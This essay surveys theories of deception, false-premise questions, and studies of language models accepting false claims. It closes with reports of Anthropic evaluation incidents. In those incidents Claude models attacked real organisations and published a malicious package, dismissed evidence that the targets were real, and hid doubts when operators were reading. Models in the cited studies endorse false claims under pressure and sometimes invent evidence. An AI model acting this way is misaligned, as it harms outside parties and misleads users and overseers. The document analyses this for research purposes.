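where p is less than 1 and ρ is some set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, m dilutes what n would have told her with something entirely wrong.

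The analyst's "above" is true but damaging. It is not deceptive on this definition, because "below" would have led the listener to assign the truth zero probability. The dishonest speaker who asserts a false claim does lie and deceive. If he had stayed silent, the listener would have known the claim was false, but his assertion gives her a credence of 0.71 that it is true.

Sobel's definition differs from the philosophers', which requires the deceiver to cause a false belief. He thinks counting every inaccurate belief as deception would be too broad, since sometimes no message could have made the receiver's beliefs accurate. On his definition, deception can occur in equilibrium between fully rational players. A poker player who sometimes bets heavily on a poor hand deceives even an opponent who knows exactly how often she bluffs, because he still doesn't know whether she is bluffing now.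 Sobel concludes that a rational receiver "is not deceived 'on average'" but may still make a worse decision on a given occasion because of what the sender said.

### Sophisticated and naive players

However, when two sides want opposite outcomes, and each is fully rational and knows that the other is, a message between them should have no effect. In 1944 the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais, but they landed in Normandy. If the Germans could learn anything useful from the fake army, their best response would hurt the Allies, who would therefore do better to send an uninformative message. Yet the Germans put too many of their forces at Calais.

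Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains this with a model he first published in 2003. Some players are naive, meaning that they start from the literal meaning of the message and think only a step or two beyond it. One naive sender tells the truth, another lies because he expects to be believed, and a third expects the receiver to see through a simple lie. Sophisticated players know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response to the mixture.

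When most players are sophisticated, the outcome is the same as if nobody had sent a message. When sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common type of naive receiver, and he may fool sophisticated receivers as well. A sophisticated receiver can't tell what kind of sender he faces, so he chooses the response that works best on average against everyone who might have sent that message, most of whom are naive. That response fails when the sender is sophisticated. Similarly, a listener who correctly believes that nine in ten speakers are honest goes wrong when she meets a liar.

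Real people are easier to fool than perfectly rational agents. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and then told the receiver a number, which could be false. The receiver did best by choosing the true number, but in one version the sender did best if the receiver chose a number two higher than the true one. Rational receivers in that version would ignore the message and always choose 3. The actual receivers let the messages influence them and tended to choose numbers that were too high, even allowing for how much information the messages contained.

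### Correct statistics and false conclusions

*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) shows that an agent who follows Bayes' rule and has only true statistics can still lose systematically. An earlier version, *Towards a Theory of Deception* (2005), introduces the idea with a Brothers Grimm tale. Seven young goats know that the wolf has a rough voice and black feet. When he comes to the door, they tell him that his voice and feet give him away, so he comes back with a soft voice and white feet. A visitor with white feet is generally unlikely to be a wolf, but the goats go wrong by applying this to a visitor they have told about the test.

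Ettinger and Jehiel's main example is a game that two players, Row and Column, play twice in succession. The table gives what Row wins and Column loses in a round, leaving out a third move that Row never makes:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

Half of the people who play Row are rational, and half are simpler players who always play U. Column knows that, over the two rounds combined, the simpler players play U all the time and the rational ones half the time, but does not know how often each kind plays U in each round. Both figures are accurate, but they do not show that a rational Row always plays U in the first round and D in the second.

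When Column sees U in the first round, he applies Bayes' rule to these figures:

P(simple | U) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

The right answer is 1/2, because everyone opens with U. Column now expects another U with probability 5/6, so he plays R to limit his loss to 3. A rational Row then plays D and wins 7. Over the two rounds Column loses 10 on average. He could have limited his expected loss to about 7.8 against any opponent by choosing between L and R at random in the right proportions.

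The loss is systematic, unlike the sophisticated receiver's mistake in Crawford's model. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that a fully rational player in that model never does worse overall than he could guarantee himself. They also say that fully rational agents "cannot be deceived", which seems to contradict Sobel, but the disagreement is mostly about what "deceived" means. Ettinger and Jehiel use it for someone who misunderstands how the deceiver behaves, while Sobel also uses it for someone who understands the deceiver's behavior but is misled on a particular occasion.

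It is less clear whether Column is irrational. Ettinger and Jehiel call such players boundedly rational. If he could easily have kept separate records for the two rounds, he was careless. If he only ever heard the combined figures, it is hard to say what he should have done with them, except that he should eventually have become suspicious as his losses mounted, because he expects to lose about 3.7 in the second round and loses 5 on average.

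People do seem to reason this coarsely. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), Ettinger and Jehiel studied a game with one period that mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, ill-intentioned senders told the truth until that period and then lied. They earned more this way than with any other tactic they used. Most receivers who had not yet heard a lie showed no caution when the important period came. The results fitted a model in which three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely.

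### Irrational with nobody to blame

The reverse case, an agent who is irrational but not deceived, is easier to construct. A traveller might prefer a taxi to the train, the train to the bus, and the bus to a taxi, even though she knows every fare and timetable and nobody has misled her. Her preferences are incoherent because no assignment of utilities can satisfy all three. An acquaintance could exploit her without deceiving her by explaining the whole scheme and then charging her a small fee for each swap round the circle (a "money pump").

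An irrational agent can be harder to deceive than a rational one. Sobel observes that a receiver whose beliefs never respond to messages cannot be deceived by them. If a man knows that nine speakers in ten are honest but ignores them all, no liar can fool him. However, he violates Bayes' rule whenever someone speaks, and in the testimony example he is wrong 20 times in 100 instead of 8.

People also make mistakes when the rules are public and nobody sends any message. Crawford describes a betting experiment by Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang with three equally likely states, A, B and C. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and Player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then bets or passes. If both bet, they receive the amounts below. Otherwise, each receives 10.

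| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

When Player 1 learns that the state is A or B, he should pass, even though betting looks better because the average of 25 and 5 is 15. Player 2 would know if the state were A and would refuse to bet, because she would get nothing. The bet can go ahead only in state B, where Player 1 gets 5. Player 2 can work this out, so if she learns that the state is B or C, she should expect Player 1 to bet only in C. She would get 5 there, so she should also pass. No bet should take place, yet half of the participants bet.

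These bettors made mistakes without being deceived, but not all of them were irrational in the traveller's sense. In Crawford's terms, many chose sensibly given an overly simple model of the other player that ignored what that player knew. Brocas and colleagues also found a group whose choices did not fit any such model.

### Would a clever enough agent always see through a liar?

A really clever listener would sometimes notice something wrong with the liar's story, so one could object that these examples limit the agent unfairly. But she could catch every lie only if each one came with evidence that ruled it out, and if she could always get that evidence and understand it.

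Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, makes the assumption explicit:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

In the testimony example, the odds before the assertion are 1 to 4, and the assertion is ten times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds afterward are 10 to 4, which is again a probability of 0.71. Intelligence can help someone work out the likelihood ratio, here ten, or think of a test that would yield better evidence, but it cannot change the ratio for the evidence she already has. If liars talk, behave and produce documents exactly as honest speakers do, a genius should end up with the same credence as anyone else who calculates correctly. Experiments can measure how well an agent can tell true assertions from false ones, but no agent can do better than its evidence allows.

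The objection works best when speakers can withhold the truth but cannot lie. Suppose that job applicants may show their exam results or keep them private, but cannot forge them. Those with the top mark will show it. A clever employer can then infer that anyone who shows nothing has a lower mark, so those with the next best mark will show theirs too, and so on until the employer can infer that anyone still silent has the worst mark. But Sobel notes that this can fail when it is not common knowledge that the speaker has the information. If some applicants have not yet received their results, the employer cannot tell them apart from those concealing bad marks.

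Being suspicious of everyone isn't a solution either. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, which Crawford also discusses, the general Cao Cao is fleeing from his enemy Kongming and must choose between an easy road and a hard one. Kongming waits on the hard road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao reasons that such a show of force must be a bluff, so he takes the hard road and walks into the ambush. The campfires truthfully signalled where Kongming was, but they deceived Cao Cao because he was clever enough to expect a lie.

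A clever agent has an advantage against systematic deception because she can learn from her record. The listener who thinks that one speaker in ten is dishonest expects to hear the claim asserted in 28 meetings out of 100. If half of the speakers are dishonest, she will hear it in 60. She should notice the difference, but she cannot tell the cause from the count alone. She would also hear 60 assertions if nine speakers in ten were honest and the claim were true about 56 per cent of the time instead of 20. In that case, she should trust each assertion more, with a credence of about 0.93. To find out which explanation is right, she has to learn whether at least some of the claims were true.

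A perfectly rational agent often won't learn enough to avoid being deceived. Jehiel (2026) argues in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* that people in a complex environment need expectations about so many situations that they are unlikely to gather enough evidence to correct every mistake. Nobody meets exactly the same situation twice, so everyone has to pool experience from situations that look alike. A deceiver who knows how his victim pools them can look for a case where the average is wrong, as the wolf in the fairy tale did when he whitened his feet to pass for the young goats' mother.

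## Questions built on false premises

A deceiver can ask a question that assumes something false, so that the listener thinks about the answer and never considers whether the assumption is true. Honest people ask such questions by accident when they are mistaken about something.

### Presupposition and accommodation

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives an example in which Peter wrongly believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. Peter never says that there is a king, but the phrase "the king of France" presupposes one. Some verbs, such as "discover", also carry presuppositions. The question "Did the voters discover that the party wants to abolish the euro?" presupposes that the party does want to abolish it.

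A presupposition usually survives when somebody negates the sentence or turns it into a question, which makes it awkward to reject. If Peter asks whether the king of France is 65 and Mary says "no", her answer still presupposes that France has a king. To reject that, she has to interrupt and say that France is a republic.

Philosophers of language, following Robert Stalnaker's work in the 1970s, describe presuppositions in terms of common ground, the things that people in a conversation jointly take for granted. A speaker presupposes something when she treats it as already part of the common ground, though often it isn't yet. A colleague may say that she has to collect her sister from the station when nobody present knew she had a sister. Her listeners then add the fact that she has a sister to the common ground. David Lewis called this accommodation in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979).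 He compared a conversation to a ball game, except that the score of a conversation tends to adjust to make what people say acceptable. If somebody says something that requires a missing presupposition, and nobody objects, the presupposition becomes part of the common ground.

Mary might answer "65" for three reasons. She may not know that France is a republic, she may know it but fail to notice the mistake, or she may notice and play along to spare Peter embarrassment. Peter has misled her only if she ends up believing that France has a king, but in all three cases he will probably conclude that she believes it too.

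### People who know better

The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer without noticing that it should be Noah. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020), Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, and included four with a wrong name. Participants who knew the right names still answered 52.3 per cent of these as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5 per cent when people instead judged whether statements such as "Moses took the animals on the ark" were true or false. More people missed the error when the wrong name was more closely related to Noah's, and the illusion disappeared when the name was "Nixon".

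Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether these people had noticed the slip and answered the question they thought the experimenter meant. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always included "can't say" as an option for students who noticed an error. Students still gave the Moses-type answer to 49 per cent of the distorted questions, and they chose "can't say" for 11 per cent of the sound ones. In a second experiment with 200 people, the researchers checked afterwards whether each participant knew the right names. Participants gave the Moses-type answer to 52 per cent of the distorted questions for which they knew the names.

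The illusion isn't mainly due to lack of effort either. Students who could gain or lose 30 cents on each question still fell for an average of 8.05 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.58 for students with no money at stake.

An older experiment by Reder and Kusbit also counts against the idea that people notice slips in a question but overlook them out of politeness. They told some people to take every question literally and others to ignore small slips. If people normally notice a slip and then overlook it, taking the question literally should be easier, because it saves them the second step. But the people told to ignore slips found the task easier, judging by their errors and response times.

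The usual explanation is partial matching. People compare a question with what they remember and answer as soon as enough of it fits, and Moses is close enough to Noah. Context can make them more careful, and they fall for fewer of these questions when the text is harder to process or the room smells of fish.

### Models under increasing pressure

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that a version of GPT-3 was misled by 72 per cent of questions with false premises. One asked who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The tempting answer was Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reported that such biases had disappeared in GPT-4. However, it tested short trick questions, and false premises in more ordinary requests have continued to mislead much later models.

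The largest study of such requests is by Sathyanathan and colleagues, who collected about 13,000 claims. Of these, 1,945 were about health, 693 came from a set of scientific claims, and 10,418 came from a game in which players write claims about Wikipedia articles to fool one another. For each claim, the researchers used five queries of increasing insistence. One claim was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, when in fact it lies to the west:

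- Level 0 asks whether the claim is true.
- Level 1 says that the user has heard it and would like to know more.
- Level 2 says that it is widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- Level 3 says that the user has credible sources and wants help writing an article to confirm it.
- Level 4 demands a comprehensive report confirming it.

Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral, and its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of about 400. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model disputed at the two extremes, with reasoning off and on. (For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means minimal reasoning.)

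| Model | Level 0, off | Level 0, on | Level 4, off | Level 4, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7 | 78.8 | 15.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.7 | 80.0 | 36.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.2 | 78.9 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 79.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7 | 84.7 | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 58.8 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on true and false claims combined by 2 to 11 percentage points. Averaged over the five levels, reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of false claims, and at level 4 they failed to challenge 37 to 70 per cent. Reasoning also led models to give fewer neutral answers, which often made them less accurate on claims that were partly true.

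With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to agree with a claim, true or false, when the user demanded a report on it than when the user merely asked about it. It disputed 84.0 per cent of false claims when asked about them but 58.8 per cent when told to write a report, while its endorsement of true claims rose from 80.3 to 91.4 per cent. Ignorance cannot explain the difference, because the claims were the same at both levels.

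But the top two levels also change the task, because users start asking for articles and reports. Someone who asks for a report confirming a claim may want advocacy, which a person might write without believing the claim. For every reasoning model except GPT-5 Mini, more than half of the drop came after level 2, when these requests began. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about 8 points between level 0 and level 2, where the user presupposes the claim but still asks for evidence. That smaller drop is a better estimate of the effect of the presupposition alone.

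Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, and the reasoning behind them. In 57 per cent of cases the model expressed doubt while reasoning but endorsed the claim anyway. It expressed doubt more often when the user was more insistent. In 82 per cent of the doubtful cases, the model made small errors while collecting supporting evidence, then built on them until it reached a coherent, confident and wrong answer. It used evidence selectively or misstated it in 43 per cent of cases. In about 12 per cent it made evidence up, almost always at levels 3 and 4.

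These figures cover only failures, so they can't establish that the models recognized that the claim was false and suppressed their doubts. If the models voice doubt just as often before a correct answer, the doubt may show only that the question was hard. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect that the models treat agreement as what the user wants, a habit that may come from training.

### Later models and other wordings

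These tests date from December 2025 and January 2026. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) includes some newer models. Jung and Gonen created more than 60,000 names for things that do not exist, such as "levamisole dermatitis", by recombining parts of real names and discarding any new name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked the models whether the thing existed, or asked a question that assumed it did. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated invented terms as real 6 per cent of the time when asked whether they existed, 27 per cent when asked about a place (such as where the thing was discovered), and 42 per cent when asked what they meant.

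The reasoning models in that study usually did worse than ordinary ones on questions that assumed something existed. But more reasoning helped GPT-OSS 20B, whose error rate on the place question fell from 73 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 44 per cent at the medium one. The poor results of reasoning models may therefore be due more to how developers train them than to the reasoning itself. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often avoid the mistake because the search finds nothing. Search doesn't always prevent it, though, since Google's explanation of the badger proverb appeared at the top of a page of search results.

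Specialist questions are still difficult. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions about quantum computing with false premises, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, a class of very hard problems. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7 per cent correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9 per cent, about 14 and 16 points below their scores on ordinary open-ended questions. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

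It also matters where in the question the misleading material appears. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, wrote 54,756 questions about 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and robotics. One situation involves a customer who wants to know whom to name in a small claims case against a chain of shops. The right category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The researchers compared three ways of pushing a model towards the wrong category:

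- naming it in the question ("Is this a consumer question?");
- asking a neutral question but adding a misleading premise, such as the customer's dissatisfaction with a shop that had closed;
- doing both.

The study tested nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions that named the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 27.5 to 61.0 per cent. On neutral questions with a misleading premise, accuracy was 67.4 to 85.2 per cent. This was higher than on neutral questions with no premise, so the premises cannot have misled the models much. Adding a misleading premise to questions that named the wrong option changed the results little. In the yes-or-no format, no model correctly answered every version of the questions about any single situation.

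Many of these questions do not strictly presuppose anything false. "Is this a consumer question?" suggests an answer without taking it for granted, and a plain "no" is enough to reject it. The study is better evidence that suggestive wording sways models, which is a broader weakness and differs from the effect of framing choices as gains or losses. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so the results do not show whether reasoning would have helped.

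### Ignorance, inattention or cooperation

Asking a model about a fact directly can show whether it accepts a false premise about that fact out of ignorance. Lachenmaier and colleagues did this with the positions of German political parties, using GPT-4o and two smaller models from 2024. They asked, for example, whether the far-right AfD favoured permanent border controls within the EU, which it does, and whether voters resented the fact that the party did not favour them. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 38.1 per cent of its answers to such loaded questions and accepted it in 41.4 per cent. The rest were unclear.

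GPT-4o rejected falsehoods much more often when it knew the relevant fact. When it got the fact wrong in at least five of six direct questions, it accepted the falsehood in all three of its answers to the loaded question about 85 per cent of the time. When it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the falsehood all three times in about 53 per cent of cases. Lack of knowledge therefore explains some of the failures, but in nearly half of the cases where the model clearly had the fact, it did not use it reliably.

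Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models imitate face-saving, the human habit of avoiding contradiction so as not to embarrass anyone. GPT-4o answered 89.5 per cent of direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes" and 63.6 per cent when it was "no". The gap fits face-saving, but it would equally fit a simple bias towards "yes" unrelated to avoiding embarrassment.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that models go along with false claims they could correct. The study gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine work request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 per cent of the claims presented alone and 10.0 per cent of those inside a request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correction rate fell from 99.0 to 68.3 per cent, and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 98.7 to 79.7 per cent.

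The problem is smaller in everyday use than these numbers suggest. The researchers tried up to ten versions of each claim, and their work requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that said nothing was partly following instructions. Still, a model that corrects a claim presented by itself but writes the same claim into a document does not lack the knowledge to correct it.

Whether the model notices the error while doing the task is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues found that the words of a false claim were about equally surprising to Qwen3.5-9B in both settings, and they conclude that it registers the error either way. But surprise measures how improbable text is, and text can be improbable without being false. Their intervention is more convincing. They computed the average difference between the model's activations when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then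 added that difference to its activations during new tasks. Its correction rate rose from 0 to 58.2 per cent, although the intervention gave it no new information about which claims were false.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about an older type of case, a single question with no task around it. The researchers tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 false claims, each framed in five ways. The model answered wrongly on 18 claims when the question presupposed the falsehood, but on only 3 in a framing the researchers label "false premise". Between these two framings, 16 claims misled it only when presupposed, and one misled it only in the "false premise" framing. Across all five framings it made 29 errors, and in 25 of them the researchers could read the true answer from its activations while it gave the false one.

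Models often seem not to notice false premises in naturally occurring questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and asked them outright whether the premises were sound. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, and the fifth scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. Politeness cannot explain these scores, because the models were asked for criticism. Signals inside the models distinguished sound premises from unsound ones somewhat better, but still with only moderate accuracy.

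The evidence supports all three explanations for models, in different situations. When a real user's question rests on an obscure mistake, models often lack the relevant knowledge or fail to notice the problem. If a false claim is one they easily correct in isolation, the surrounding request makes them go along with it. In people, the Moses experiments rule out ignorance and are strong evidence against cooperation, which leaves failure to notice as the remaining explanation.

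The two cases are more alike than this suggests, since people's confidence drops on Moses questions even when they answer wrongly. In both, the mismatch seems to leave some trace without affecting the answer. But people catch blatant errors, such as "Nixon" in place of "Moses". *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) used blatant political falsehoods that its researchers expected people to reject, and models accepted many of them. That suggests a different mechanism, although the researchers did not put the questions to people. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether office workers would put a false claim into a report for their boss, and many might have done so without objecting.

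### When going along is right

Accommodation, or accepting what a speaker takes for granted, is usually harmless, and conversation depends on it. When a colleague mentions her sister, nobody asks for proof that she has one. A user may also intend a premise as a hypothetical, and an experiment by Madiraju shows how hard it is to distinguish accepting a hypothetical from gullibility. He added an unsupported premise to school arithmetic problems. When told that Jones was born in Ohio, a model replied that it could not work out the total in dollars because the problem gave no financial information. But when the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. Across four models, such objections were 8 to 30 percentage points less common when the premise was usable. Madiraju accepts $42 as a legitimate answer, since the user supplied the price and nothing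 contradicted it.

Making models more suspicious can also lead them to reject true premises. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found that methods that caught more false presuppositions usually also "corrected" more true ones. In one test on questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96 per cent of false presuppositions but accepted only 31 per cent of true ones.

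Wang and colleagues also read 100 real questions to chatbots and judged that about 13 contained a false presupposition. If 13 of every 100 presuppositions were false, a checker as suspicious as Gemini's would catch about 12 of them and wrongly challenge about 60 of the 87 true ones. At that rate of falsehood, simply answering the question scored best overall. (People asking about medicine or law may be wrong more often.)

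Whether a challenge is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm of leaving a false premise uncorrected and C the cost of a needless challenge. If 13 per cent of premises are false and the model cannot tell which, it should challenge one only if

0.13 × H > 0.87 × C

or when H is more than about 6.7 times C. A patient's mistake about chemotherapy could easily meet that condition, while a tourist's mistake about the Sphinx probably would not. A model with no other information can therefore let most premises pass without being irrational, and will sometimes be misled as a result.

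This defence does not cover premises that the model has good reason to reject. If the model disputes a claim whenever someone asks about it directly, it has much better evidence about that claim than the 13 per cent average, and a correction would often add only one sentence for the user to read. Mary may be right to leave Peter's reference to a king uncorrected at a dinner party, but not if Peter is about to write to the palace.

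## Discounting evidence that conflicts with the task

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, mistakenly told several Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. A model can reasonably accept a premise when it has seen no evidence against it, but these models kept working for hours as evidence grew that the premise was false.

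In motivated reasoning, a person weighs evidence so as to reach the conclusion that suits her aims. This differs from an honest mistake, in which she weighs the evidence fairly but ends up wrong because some of it is false. The psychologist Leon Festinger's example was a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji explains that a rational agent would stop smoking, but the smoker is more likely to find fault with the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

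Discounting contrary evidence can be reasonable. Suppose an agent has good grounds for odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated, and then sees independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, each sign doubles the odds that the surroundings are real. After three signs the odds still favour a simulation by about 12 to 1, but after ten they favour reality by about 10 to 1. An agent may therefore be reasoning well if it still thinks it is in a simulation after three signs, but not after ten. It is often hard to judge how strong a sign is, though. If a good simulation would contain the same sign, seeing it is no evidence either way.

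### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents the company had found among 141,006 test runs. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find secret information on another machine. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error left the internet connection open. Neither company knew this, so the prompt misled the models even though nobody meant to deceive them.

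Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost contact with its target, looked for alternatives and broke into an unrelated organisation's system.

In July, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. It wrote that the models had mostly acted on a "false belief" about whether their environment was real, and had reached that belief "arguably reasonably". Tests of this kind often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that the exercise had reached the real internet. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves would be disposed to act against their developers' intentions.

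According to the July post, Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date as proof that the scene was staged. When automatic security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors. Anthropic thought that a human participant who had to go to as much trouble as Mythos 5 did would have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

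### Why the diagnosis changed

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and had examined the first three much more closely. It now wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

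Anthropic mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning, but it also stopped recorded runs at chosen points, changed what the model had just seen or asked it a question, and had the model continue many times. These reruns, which are impossible with a human suspect, let researchers look for differences between an agent with honest but mistaken beliefs and one with biased reasoning. The honest agent should judge a piece of evidence the same way whether or not the result is convenient. It should become less confident as contrary evidence comes in, and if its false belief is what makes an action seem harmless, it should act differently when that belief weakens.

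During the run, Mythos 5 usually dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and they classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise did not address the question.

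That comparison alone does not prove bias, because the copies had not read the prompt. Someone whose employer has told her she is in a simulation will reasonably judge more things to be simulated. But the prompt cannot explain why the model's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. This fell to about 15 per cent within some 200 actions and was near zero when it published the package. Evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating, so an honest reasoner should have acknowledged the possibility more often. The figure later recovered to between 30 and 40 per cent, after software had replaced the record of the run with a summary for the second time.

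The model's stated belief also had surprisingly little effect on its actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit itself to the package, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way. If the model had found the attack acceptable only because it believed it was in a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have prevented some attacks.

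Mythos 5 did change course, though only when the evidence allowed no other interpretation. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The model behaved most like Festinger's smoker when it was questioned. When it admitted a small chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and declared that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that the target was real at 5 per cent. When the questioner pointed out that it had promised not to attack a real target, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. It had received no new evidence between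 the two answers, and it was not conceding to the questioner, who was plainly suggesting that it should stop.

The model's reasoning may not have fully expressed its doubts. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic also used a method that translates a model's activations into plain descriptions. Of 234 actions in which the reasoning referred to a simulation, 44 had descriptions indicating that something was real. But these descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

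### The other models

The internal research model took the question more seriously, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed, since some replies came back implausibly fast for a real connection. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. Fresh copies judged that 66 per cent of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original model had judged only 31 per cent that way. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it always admitted that it had, at least in part.

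Unlike Mythos 5, this model acted on its stated belief. In the original run, it stopped attacking when it recognised the name of a real company. Stopping then was partly luck, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. It never stopped when the statement was instead that the internet was simulated. July's account of a model acting on a false belief fits this case fairly well, except that biased reading of the evidence helped produce the belief.

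Opus 4.7 had no need to explain away evidence that the company was real, because it accepted this and assumed that the organisers had included the company in the exercise. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed how often the model acted against the company's system (about 69 per cent of replays before and 67 per cent after). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model rarely considered permission unprompted, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that nobody had. This looks more like inattention than motivated reasoning. The model took a real company with almost the right name for the target, much as people often answer the question of how many animals Moses took on the ark without noticing that it should say Noah.

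The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it attacked outside systems, which it nearly always took to be part of the exercise.

### Biased, but was it motivated?

These results show biased reasoning more clearly than they show a motive. The best test for a motive would keep the evidence the same and change what the agent stands to gain from each conclusion. Anthropic came close to this with the internal model by telling it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic offered the same option during the model's long deliberation about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. The need to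 finish evidently helped cause the attack. But Anthropic measured what the model did, not whether it read the evidence more fairly once it was free to stop.

Habit may account for some of the bias. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three turns of its own activity had followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two models. A model that tends to continue what it has been doing will also tend to continue a mistaken line of thought, even if the mistake serves no purpose.

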